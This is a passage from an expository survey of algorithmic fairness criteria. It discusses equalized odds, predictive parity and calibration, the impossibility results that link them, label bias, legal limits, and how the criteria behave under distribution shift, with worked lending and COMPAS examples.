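ROCF also raised the FOR gap on COMPAS from 3 points to 15, so a defendant whom the adjusted model marked negative would have a noticeably different chance of reoffending depending on race. The gap would be roughly as large if the model flagged nobody, because each group's FOR would then equal its base rate. In the similar data that Gultchin and colleagues used, the base rates were 53% and 39%.

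A second experiment limited the gaps in TPR, PPV and FOR to 10 points and placed no limit on the FPR or the share marked positive. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68% to 65%, and all four gaps in error rates and predictive values averaged between 8 and 12 points. For men and women in the income data, the best rule found using the test data had gaps of 7 to 10 points and lost no accuracy. With five racial groups, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the FPR gap grew from 9 points to 57.

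With two groups and a tolerance of about 10 points, a trained model can come fairly close to both standards with a modest loss of accuracy. Neither experiment limited only the gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV, so the loss from limiting just those three is unknown. The first experiment also required nearly equal approval rates, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

### How often small gaps are possible

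Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorem matters less in practice than researchers assume, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They rounded all rates to whole percentages and, for many pairs of base rates, counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. When they raised the permitted gap between the groups in FPR, FNR and PPV from zero to 10 points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314.

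For the same difference in base rates, they found more combinations when both rates were close to 50%. Chouldechova's identity explains this because it uses the odds of each group's base rate. Base rates of 40% and 50% correspond to odds that differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas for 10% and 20% the factor is 2.25, so the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates or positive predictive values must differ more to satisfy the identity.

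Such a count shows only what is arithmetically possible, so Bell and colleagues also used five real datasets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and American census surveys. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a way of grouping people. For each pairing, a solver searched for a set of people, 70% of them with positive labels, whose selection would keep the gaps in FPR, FNR and PPV small. It found such a set for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 pairings.

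| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, men and women | 49%, 44% | any |
| Travel time, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk, women and men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German examination, rural and urban students | 27%, 9% | none |

The employment and travel-time outcomes come from the American census survey, and the diabetes data come from a questionnaire at a hospital in Bangladesh.

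The solver had access to everyone's label when it selected a set of people. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set exists, so does a model that would select it, since a function could list the people in the set. They leave open how to find such a model. Jiang and Dobriban object that this reasoning assumes a classifier can assign any labels to the test data. They add that the approach involves adjusting features of the population that are usually outside a developer's control.

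The test is also easier to pass when few people are selected. Suppose the lender approved only 50 applicants from each group, and 35 of the 50 in each group would repay. The PPV would be 70% for both groups, the TPR would be 7% for Blue and 12% for Green, and the FPR would be 3% for Blue and 2% for Green. Every gap would be below 5 points, but the lender would refuse about nine in ten good borrowers, and a good Green borrower would be 1.7 times as likely to get a loan as a good Blue one. The effect of selecting few people probably helps explain why the diabetes data allowed small gaps despite base rates 45 points apart.

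### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) come closer to meeting both standards by requiring the score to be calibrated within groups and the decisions to have equal error rates. A lender can already combine these by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but Reich and Vijaykumar use the same cutoff for everyone. A lender with a calibrated score learns nothing more about repayment from an applicant's group, so it has no reason to set different cutoffs. The designer therefore has to construct a score that produces equal error rates at the shared cutoff.

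A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with cutoff c exactly when, in every group, the PPV is at least c and the FOR is below c. The condition is necessary because the PPV is the average score of the approved applicants, who all score at least c, and the FOR is the average score of the refused applicants, who all score below c. It is sufficient because the designer can give each approved applicant their group's PPV as a score and each refused applicant their group's FOR.

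The lender's best rule with equalized odds meets this condition at a cutoff of 50%, with these scores:

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Score of approved applicants | 80% | 63% |
| Score of refused applicants | 33% | 18% |

These scores are calibrated, and approving everyone above 50% produces equal error rates. But a score with only two values per group discards a lot of information. The second stage of the method therefore uses a linear program to search for the most accurate calibrated score that leads to the same error rates. The program moves some people from one score to another at random.

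This avoids the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a single score that must meet every condition. Chouldechova's conflict remains, because the PPVs of the decisions are still 80% and 63%. The score also has to leave out information to produce the equal error rates. In the solution described earlier, the lender refused 61 Blue applicants who had a 90% chance of repaying, and their scores would now have to be below 50%.

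The method can also fail when the cutoff is very high or very low. If the lender approved every applicant who scored above 20%, a calibrated score could give equal error rates only if the lender approved everyone. The best common point on the ROC curves has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 42%, which would leave a Blue FOR of 21%, just above the cutoff. Better data raise the ROC curves and make more cutoffs possible.

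Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 54% and removed the differences in error rates between the races while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending example, they used an American household survey with more than 1,800 features to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. They equalized only the TPRs for people with more and less education, which went from 80% and 66% to 73% for both groups. The lender's loss rose by about 3%, and requiring calibration did not increase it further.

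### Group membership and the law

ROCF requires each person's group at the time of the decision, since it uses different thresholds and lotteries for different groups. Reich and Vijaykumar's lender doesn't need this information, but whoever calculates the score does. META can work without it by estimating the group from other features. Celis and colleagues point out that a classifier that uses the group as an input can give different answers to two otherwise identical people, which may amount to disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

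In the United States, section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who applied ROCF to a hiring test would be doing something close to what section 703(l) forbids. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. It doesn't mention cutoffs, so it is less clear whether it allows a correction meant to reduce a disparity.

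Leaving out protected characteristics also has drawbacks. In Reich and Vijaykumar's lending example, a model trained without them had TPRs of 60% and 52% for the two groups, both lower than under their method, and the lender's loss was 11% higher.

### Enough people in each group

All these methods estimate rates from past cases, and small groups make the estimates unreliable. Suppose a lender has records of 200 approved applicants in each group, 65% of whom repaid. The standard error of the difference between the two PPVs is then almost 5 percentage points, as large as the gap that Jiang and Dobriban tried to enforce. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,550 approved applicants per group.

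In their results for COMPAS, where fewer than 1,900 people were available for adjusting the decisions, the PPV gap averaged 7 points on new data despite the limit of 5, with a standard deviation of 4. For men and women in the much larger income survey, it averaged 5 points and hardly varied. Dividing people more finely makes the problem worse, because each group becomes smaller while the largest difference in base rates stays the same or grows.

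## Whether a gap between groups shows unfairness

Jiang and Dobriban's method reduced the gaps between groups but lowered accuracy by several points. That loss of accuracy is justified only if the gaps are a sign of unfair treatment. Some researchers deny that they are, because a decision maker who holds everyone to one standard can still produce large gaps. Others distrust the records that auditors use to calculate the gaps.

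### How the spread of risk creates gaps

Suppose a lender can sort applicants into only two categories, those with an 80% chance of repaying and those with a 20% chance. It approves everyone whose chance is above 50%. Half of the 1,000 Blue applicants are in the 80% category, but only a quarter of the 1,000 Green applicants are.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and would repay | 400 | 200 |
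| Approved, but would default | 100 | 50 |
| Refused, but would repay | 100 | 150 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FOR | 20% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 57% |
| FPR | 20% | 8% |

The lender gives the same answer to everyone with the same chance of repaying and satisfies sufficiency exactly. Yet a good Green borrower is much less likely to get a loan than a good Blue one, because more of the good Green borrowers are in the lower category. To raise the Green TPR to 80%, the lender would have to approve 400 Green applicants from that category, and 320 of them would default.

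Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023) that error rates are a poor guide to fairness. In their view, fairness depends on whether people at the margin, close to the threshold, face the same standard in every group, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, and they knew of it from tests for discrimination by human decision makers. Lawmakers have nevertheless been drawn to error rates. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

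Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the argument with diabetes, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in the data have the disease. If doctors screen everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who don't. Doctors could remove such differences by using separate thresholds. For example, they would screen 75% of each group if they set the threshold at 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. But some Asian patients with a relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white patients with a very low risk would get a pointless one.

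Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that when risks vary continuously, the best single threshold produces unequal FPRs for almost every combination of risk distributions. In the exceptions, a tiny change in either group's risks would be enough to make the FPRs unequal. The theorem concerns only exact equality, so a gap of a tenth of a point is as consistent with it as a gap of 20 points.

The argument counts against predictive parity too, because a group's PPV also depends on people far above the threshold.

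Screening is a favorable example for this argument because high-risk patients benefit from the test. High-risk defendants do not benefit from detention, so moving a court's threshold helps some defendants and may harm the public, and people disagree about how to weigh these effects. The spread of risk also depends partly on the data the decision maker collects. Each group's average estimated risk equals its base rate whatever data the lender uses, but the data determine how far individual estimates lie from that average. With better data on Green applicants, the lender could recognize more of the 150 good borrowers it now refuses. A gap that comes from the spread of risk may therefore still reflect a failure to collect good data.

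### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven criteria, including equal error rates and equal predictive values. Hedden uses a thought experiment to argue that only calibration within groups can be a requirement of fairness.

Hedden imagines people who each receive a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reports the chance on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do better. He then puts 20 people in each room and assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

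| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |

The predictor violates equalized odds, predictive parity, and every other criterion on Hedden's list except calibration, although the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems don't apply. This happens because most coins in room A are clear cases, while those in room B have a chance of heads close to 50%. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

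The example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, and Hedden gives a reason to think it is one, because without it the same score could mean different things for different groups. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, since fairness may also restrict what information a predictor uses, such as group membership. These requirements can conflict. If the coins had no labels, and every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, a calibrated predictor would have to use the room. Hedden would then be inclined to give up the ban on using group membership.

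His conclusion applies only to predictions, and a court can still use a fair prediction unfairly. He also accepts that a gap may be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear cases each group contains. He notes that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, so a gap as large as the one between his rooms would be more suspicious between two such groups.

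### Who should bear the cost of uncertainty

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, but a credit score usually describes how other people with similar records behaved, so a lender may refuse a reliable borrower because of what those people did. Even if equal error rates are unnecessary for coins, they may therefore still be necessary for borrowers.

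Another response is to modify the criteria, as Beigang (2023) does in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* to make equalized odds and predictive parity compatible. Hedden's rooms suggest why a change could help, since the difference between the rooms disappears when only people with identical coins are compared. For borrowers, though, someone would have to decide which facts make two people alike, a decision the original criteria don't require.

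Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend the more general principle that some feature of people must justify giving them different outcomes, and that people who are equal in that feature should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If repaying justifies a loan, the principle requires borrowers who would repay to have the same chance of approval in every group, which is equal opportunity. If the justification is instead the chance of repaying, as far as the lender can know it, the lender with two categories already complies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people are entitled to a decision that fits their future behavior or one that fits the available evidence.

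Raghavan's survey, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, describes further arguments on both sides. The philosopher Robert Long holds that procedural fairness requires calibration and that error rates don't affect it. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman replies that calibration concerns beliefs, while fairness concerns actions. Nathan Srebro, who helped propose equalized odds, complains that the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

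Hellman suggests looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it may show how a decision maker weighs the two errors. But the ratio also depends on the spread of risk. The lender with two categories makes 100 errors of each kind for Blue applicants, but 50 false positives and 150 false negatives for Green applicants. Its threshold of 50% gives the two errors equal weight in both groups, so we can't infer its priorities from the difference in ratios. Hellman treats the ratio only as possible evidence of unfairness, which is safer than treating it as proof.

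Hedden's example is convincing against the claim that every fair prediction has equal error rates. Srebro's complaint is instead about who should suffer when nobody can predict well. A lender who can't tell the 150 good Green borrowers from the others in their category may have done nothing wrong in refusing them, but they still go without a loan. A society could reasonably want the lender or the public to share that loss.

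### Calibrated scores that leave out information

Calibration provides little guarantee of equitable decisions, as Sharad Goel, a co-author of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warned in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. Suppose the lender with two categories sorts Green applicants by checking their rent payments, and then stops checking. It now knows only that 35% of Green applicants would repay, so it gives all of them a calibrated score of 35% and refuses them all.

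The new score is still perfectly calibrated within both groups, and the lender still applies one threshold, but it no longer approves the 200 good Green borrowers it used to approve. A lender who wanted to exclude Green applicants could leave out the rent payments on purpose, and a test of calibration would not detect it. An auditor who saw that the TPRs were now 80% and zero would at least ask what had happened. Error rates can therefore help find a problem even if equalizing them is the wrong remedy.

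Leaving out information can also make a risk score miscalibrated within groups. COMPAS does not use a defendant's sex, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women in Broward County with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A woman with a seven was roughly as likely to reoffend as a man with a five, so a court that applied the same cutoff to both would hold women to a stricter standard. The same problem arises in diabetes screening when the risk model omits race. Patients whose estimated risk is at a 1.5% threshold then have an actual risk of about 1% if they are white and 3% if they are Asian.

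Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that ignoring group membership generally makes decisions worse when the group adds predictive information. They argue that a court could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety if it took sex into account. They acknowledge that a race-specific medical score might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that different rules for men and women might reduce trust in the courts. The law also sometimes forbids such scores.

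### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. For COMPAS, however, the label was a new arrest, and police may arrest innocent people or overlook guilty ones more often in one group than in another. The measured correlation between label and group could then come partly from differences in policing.

Suppose 30% of defendants in each of two groups, Blue and Green, will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 70% of those who will and 20% of those who won't, so it meets both equalized odds and predictive parity. But the police wrongly record a new offense for a fifth of the Green defendants who did not reoffend, at the same rate whether or not the tool had flagged them. Of 1,000 Green defendants, 440 now appear to have reoffended instead of 300. The tool had flagged 350 of the 1,000, and 238 of those 350 now appear to have reoffended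 instead of 210.

| | Blue, and the truth for Green | Green, according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 44% |
| TPR | 70% | 54% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | 60% | 68% |
| FOR | 14% | 31% |

An auditor with these records would conclude that the tool is too lenient toward Green defendants, because those it flags seem to reoffend more often than flagged Blue defendants and it seems to miss more Green reoffenders. If the developer then calibrated the scores to the records, the tool would become unfair. Green defendants with a true risk of 37.5% would receive a score of 50%, because a fifth of the 62.5% who don't reoffend would be falsely recorded as reoffending. A 50% threshold for both groups would then be stricter for Green defendants, and no test of calibration on the same records could reveal this.

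In ProPublica's data, the PPV and FOR were also somewhat higher for Black defendants. False records of this kind could produce that pattern, but so could a real difference in behavior, and we cannot distinguish these two explanations using the data.

The measured false positive rate is still correct in the example because the false records are equally common among flagged and unflagged defendants. ProPublica's gap in false positive rates would remain if errors like these were corrected. It might not remain if police were more likely to wrongfully arrest people with high scores, for instance because those people lived in heavily patrolled neighborhoods.

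### Fairness constraints as a correction for biased labels

A fairness constraint may make a model more accurate if the training data are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when this happens, assuming that two groups have equal true base rates but the training data misrepresent one of them.

Suppose an employer trains a model on past ratings of job applicants. In each group, half of the applicants have a promising résumé, and 80% of the promising applicants are qualified, compared with 20% of the others. The best rule is to hire the promising applicants from both groups. But past raters marked half of the qualified applicants in the Green group as unqualified. According to the ratings, only 40% of promising Green applicants are qualified, so a model trained only for accuracy would reject every Green applicant.

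Requiring equal TPRs corrects this. The raters' mistakes removed the same fraction of qualified applicants from the promising and unpromising categories, so the best rule still has a measured TPR of 80% in both groups. A model that rejected all Green applicants would have a TPR of zero for that group, so it would have to reject all Blue applicants too, which would cause many errors. In this example, the most accurate model with equal TPRs is the best rule, as long as Green applicants make up less than three quarters of the total.

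Requiring equalized odds would exclude the best rule here, because its measured FPR is 20% for Blue applicants and 40% for Green ones. The Green rate is higher because many qualified Green applicants now count as false positives. Requiring predictive parity would also exclude the rule, since its measured PPV is 80% for Blue applicants and 40% for Green ones.

Blum and Stangl also consider data from which some qualified Green applicants are missing. Equalized odds works in that case, under the same conditions as equal TPRs, because the missing people change neither error rate of the best rule. Another remedy is to give the remaining qualified Green applicants more weight in training. This works when the data have only missing people or only wrong ratings, but it can fail when they have both. Suppose a quarter of Green applicants are qualified. If the raters mark half of these as unqualified,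 and two thirds of the unqualified applicants are missing, a quarter of the Green applicants left in the data are still rated qualified, so the developer would see nothing to correct.

If the misrepresented group is no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, requiring equal TPRs recovers the best rule however severe the bias is. But the proof relies on strong assumptions: the best rule selects the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both, mistakes in the ratings are unrelated to applicants' other features, and the training data is unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and models. It proves that training with equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier of a given kind if that classifier is fair and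 robust and the bias meets simple conditions.

Which error rate to equalize also depends on the direction of the mistakes. The raters in the hiring example turned positives into negatives, which left the TPR intact. In the arrest example, the police turned negatives into positives, which left the FPR intact, so a developer would have to equalize FPRs instead. Anyone who wants to use a fairness constraint to correct for errors in the data needs to know what those errors are, which the records alone seldom show.

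### Removing the influence of group from the data

Wrong records are only one possible source of a base-rate gap. A group may repay less often because past discrimination left its members with lower wages and savings. The records are then accurate, but some people would still object to holding the lower repayment rate against the group's members.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, propose changing the data for both reasons. The changed data would approximate an imaginary world in which a protected attribute such as race has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through something like debt. Base rates are equal in that world, so a model can satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity together.

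A developer first draws a diagram of which variables influence which others. An algorithm then replaces the values that the protected attribute has affected. One of the two methods tested keeps each person's rank within their own group but gives them the value at that rank in the other group. Roughly speaking, a Black applicant with more debt than 30% of similar Black applicants receives the debt level that is higher than that of 30% of similar white applicants. The method changes the outcomes as well as the features. The other method, fairadapt, similarly constructs a "fair twin" for each person.

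Both methods were applied to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The table gives the gaps between the two groups, in percentage points, for models trained and tested on each version of the data.

| Data | Share marked positive | FPR | FNR | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 16 | 18 | 11 | 0.716 |
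| Changed by fairadapt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.712 |
| Changed by matching ranks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.713 |

In 25 simulated datasets, where the imaginary world was known, both methods also brought all these gaps below 4 points on average.

Leininger and colleagues conclude that practitioners no longer have to choose between the criteria. The mortgage results don't establish this for real borrowers, because the test data were changed too. The small gaps mean the model predicts the altered outcomes equally well for both groups. If the lender used the model on actual applicants whose base rates still differed, the conflict between the criteria would return. The study also doesn't show whether the additional borrowers would repay, because the label in this dataset is whether a lender approved the application.

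Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that their method also depends on a correct causal diagram and that they treated every influence of race on the outcome as unjust. Someone who thought it legitimate to consider debt, for example, would want to keep the part of that influence that passes through debt. The case for changing the data is strongest where the records are false. If a borrower really is less likely to repay, a lender that ignores this may leave the borrower with a default.

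### Changing the decision or the institution

Green thinks the debate about fairness criteria is too narrow. The usual approach, which he calls formal algorithmic fairness, examines a single decision in isolation. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores is fair in this formal sense, yet it reproduces the effects of unequal schools. He proposes substantive algorithmic fairness instead, in which reformers reduce both the social inequalities that make groups differ before the decision and the harm to people whom the decision goes against.

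The first part would narrow the base-rate gap, which would reduce the conflict. The second would leave the conflict in place but make it less important. Raghavan describes a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to treat a high risk score as a sign that a defendant needs support. Raghavan points out that predictions of who needs help would still have unequal error rates or poor calibration when base rates differ. But a false positive would then mean an unnecessary offer of help instead of an unnecessary stay in jail. False negatives would still matter if help were scarce.

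Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a related case for studying the whole institution. He considers error rates a useful warning sign but argues against treating any fairness measure as a constraint to satisfy, partly because a tool's effects depend on the people who use it. After Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the score alone would have missed. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

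Some complaints, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry calls non-comparative, have nothing to do with comparing groups. Narayanan's examples include software that rates job applicants from videos. Journalists found that one such product gave the same video a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A hiring tool that works no better than a coin toss has equal error rates in every group, so it could pass an audit for equalized odds while treating all applicants badly. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they haven't committed even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity.

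Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, proposes judging decisions by their effects on people's welfare instead of by fairness criteria. He argues that most of the criteria measure departures from profit maximization. Suppose an employer knows only each applicant's group and hires from both groups, although one is less productive. It could earn more by hiring more people from the other group. Equal average productivity among those hired, a version of predictive parity, is therefore a test of whether the employer is maximizing profit. The argument fits predictive parity better than equalized odds, because equalized odds reduced the lender's profit by a fifth in the FICO study. Kasy answers that the criteria agree with one another and with profit when the employer maximizes profit, but this can hold only if the employer knows almost exactly how productive each person will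 be. The lender with two categories maximized its expected profit and still had very unequal error rates.

Under these proposals, someone still has to make difficult choices about how much inequality an institution should try to correct, and Green admits that such questions are politically contested. Narayanan gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 offered free same-day delivery in neighborhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in those areas. He considers this unjust, but thinks the public should decide through democratic politics how much of the country's past injustice a company has to remedy. Raghavan adds that private companies may lack both the expertise and the incentive for such a task.

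Someone must also choose the thresholds, and that choice determines each group's error rates and predictive values. Narayanan accepts this and wants better evidence for the choice. He cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk. A court that accepted this finding would not detain anyone on the basis of a score, so its false positive rate would be zero for every group. A lender, however, must approve some applicants to stay in business, so it has to set a threshold and accept the gaps that result.

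## When the link between label and group changes after training

A lender chooses its thresholds using past applicants, so the gaps it accepts between groups are gaps among those people. Later applicants may differ, for example because a recession lowers repayment in one group more than in another, or because a new branch attracts people with different incomes and debts. Whether the lender's balance between the criteria still holds depends on what has changed.

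### When only the base rates change

Suppose the lender meets equalized odds, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, and the Green base rate then rises from 30% to 40%. Good Green borrowers have the same mix of features as before, and so do bad ones. The lender's rule therefore still approves 70% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 Green applicants, the lender now makes 280 good loans and 120 bad ones, so the Green PPV rises from 60% to 70%. The Green FOR rises from 14% to 20%.

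In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study changes where base rates may shift by different amounts in different groups, but the distribution of features given label and group stays the same. They prove that a fixed rule that satisfies equalized odds before the change still satisfies it exactly afterward. TPR and FPR depend only on how features are distributed among people with the same label and group, so the rule keeps both rates. Its approval rates and PPVs generally change.

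In the example, the change narrows the PPV gap from 18 points to 8. But a lender that had started with predictive parity would have lost it. Before the change, matching both the TPR and the PPV required a Green FPR of 8.6%, which gave both groups a PPV of 78%. With a Green base rate of 40%, the same rule's PPV for Green rises to 84%.

Chouldechova's identity implies that predictive parity continues to hold only if the base odds change by the same factor in both groups, because TPR / FPR is now fixed in each group. If the Blue base rate fell from 50% to 40%, its odds would fall by a third, and the Green base rate would have to fall from 30% to about 22%. In their theorem, Asiaee and Aryan describe the constraint on the base rates only as nonlinear, but the equation in their proof reduces to this condition.

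The experiment tested the theory on synthetic data in which the two groups' base rates, 30% and 50%, swapped after training. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps.

| Thresholds | Accuracy | Approval-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7% | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Reset for equal approval rates | 81.0% | 2 | 15 | 23 |

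The unchanged model kept its small gap in error rates but had a large gap in PPV. Resetting the thresholds to equalize approval rates widened both gaps. The result confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumption behind it, because Asiaee and Aryan generated the data to satisfy that assumption.

Their method for resetting the thresholds needs no new outcomes. A group's approval rate is FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR), so a lender that knows its error rates can calculate the base rate from the approval rate. If Green approvals rise from 35% to 40%, the new base rate must be (40 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 40%. The lender can then correct each Green score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, here 1.56. A score of 30% becomes 40%, and a score of 60% becomes 70%.

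However, correcting the scores can undo equalized odds. If the lender keeps its cutoff at 50%, it will start approving Green applicants whose old scores were between 39% and 50%, which raises the Green TPR and FPR. The guarantee of equalized odds holds only if the lender doesn't change its decisions, even after learning that they rest on outdated risks. Asiaee and Aryan consider predictive parity much harder to restore without new outcomes and give no procedure for it, although their formula lets a lender forecast the PPV gap.

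### When only the mix of features changes

Now suppose that the mix of applicants changes for the lender with four calibrated score values and a threshold of 50%, but each kind of applicant repays as often as before. Of every 1,000 Green applicants, the number who score 90% rises from 30 to 150, and the number who score 60% falls from 240 to 100. The number who score 30% falls from 280 to 150, and the number who score 10% rises from 450 to 600.

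| | Blue | Green, before | Green, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| TPR | 78% | 57% | 65% |
| FPR | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| PPV | 78% | 63% | 78% |
| FOR | 22% | 18% | 14% |

The scores are still calibrated, but all four rates have moved for Green applicants. The PPV gap has disappeared and the FPR gap has grown from 8 points to 14, although the lender changed nothing. The base rates are the same, so a lender that monitored only the label-group correlation would have noticed no change.

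*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that calibration survives this kind of change under two conditions. The score must equal the true chance of a positive label for every combination of features, and the new population must contain no combinations that were absent from the training data. A score that is calibrated only on average can become miscalibrated. For example, if a lender gives every Green applicant a calibrated score of 30%, that score will be too low once better-qualified people apply.

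| | Only base rates change | Only the mix of features changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, for fixed decisions | holds | can fail |
| Predictive parity, for fixed decisions | usually fails | can fail |
| Calibration of an ideal score | fails | holds |

Predictive parity in the narrow sense is therefore the least durable of the three. Some people favor it because predictions should mean the same thing in every group, but that reason supports calibrated scores more strongly than equal PPVs in the decisions.

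### Which kind of change is more likely

Van Amsterdam suggests using the direction of causation to judge which metrics should stay the same. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from its symptoms is inferring a cause from its effects. A specialist clinic sees a larger share of sick patients than a family doctor does, but the disease may produce the same symptoms in both places, so TPR and FPR should stay the same. A doctor who forecasts heart attacks from age and cholesterol is predicting an effect from its causes. The clinic's patients may be older, but people of the same age and cholesterol level should face the same risk, so calibration should hold.

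Predicting loan default or reoffending looks more like forecasting, since income and debt help cause default. By this reasoning, a lender should expect its model's calibration to last longer than its error rates. But Asiaee and Aryan list credit risk and recidivism among the cases where features keep their distribution given the outcome, which is the condition required for equalized odds to carry over. Their assumption is more convincing for medical tests than for loans, although some credit data, such as recent missed payments, may be symptoms of existing financial trouble.

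The evidence for the causal account is limited. Van Amsterdam used data from a review of 1,170 studies that had tested published heart-disease models on new patients. Changes in AUC varied about eight times as much for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models, and the review had no usable figures on calibration. Other reviews have found that the TPR and FPR of diagnostic tests do vary with how common the disease is. Many models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors, so a pure change of either kind is probably rare.

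Sometimes the relationship between features and outcomes changes too, and then neither guarantee applies. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The study trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age when arrests were less common. A model with six features was well calibrated for the older group but overestimated the younger group's risk by 89%. A model with 35 features overestimated it by 56%.

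The simple model's predictions for the younger group were about 2.2 times too high for white people and a small number of others grouped with them, 2.0 times for Latinos and 1.7 times for Black people. The same score would therefore have overstated white people's risk the most, but each group had only a few hundred members, so these differences may be due to chance. Montana and colleagues also found that the risk factors predicted arrest differently in the two generations, and lowering every score to match the new arrest rate would not have corrected for that.

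### Training for a different correlation

Roh and colleagues propose a way for developers to account for a known change in the base-rate gap before training a new model. A correlation shift, in their terms, is any difference in label-group correlation between the training data and the data the model is used on.

A fairness correction designed for a strong correlation becomes too large when the correlation weakens. Suppose the lender with bell-curve scores wants equal approval rates when the base rates are 50% for Blue applicants and 30% for Green ones. It can approve 45% of each group by keeping a threshold for Blue applicants that gives a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%, and using a more lenient one for Green applicants that gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. If the Green base rate then rises to 50%, the lender will approve 55% of Green applicants and only 45% of Blue ones. The groups' TPRs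 and FPRs will still differ by 10 points each, and the PPVs will be 78% for Blue applicants and 73% for Green ones. A single threshold for both groups would now close all of these gaps.

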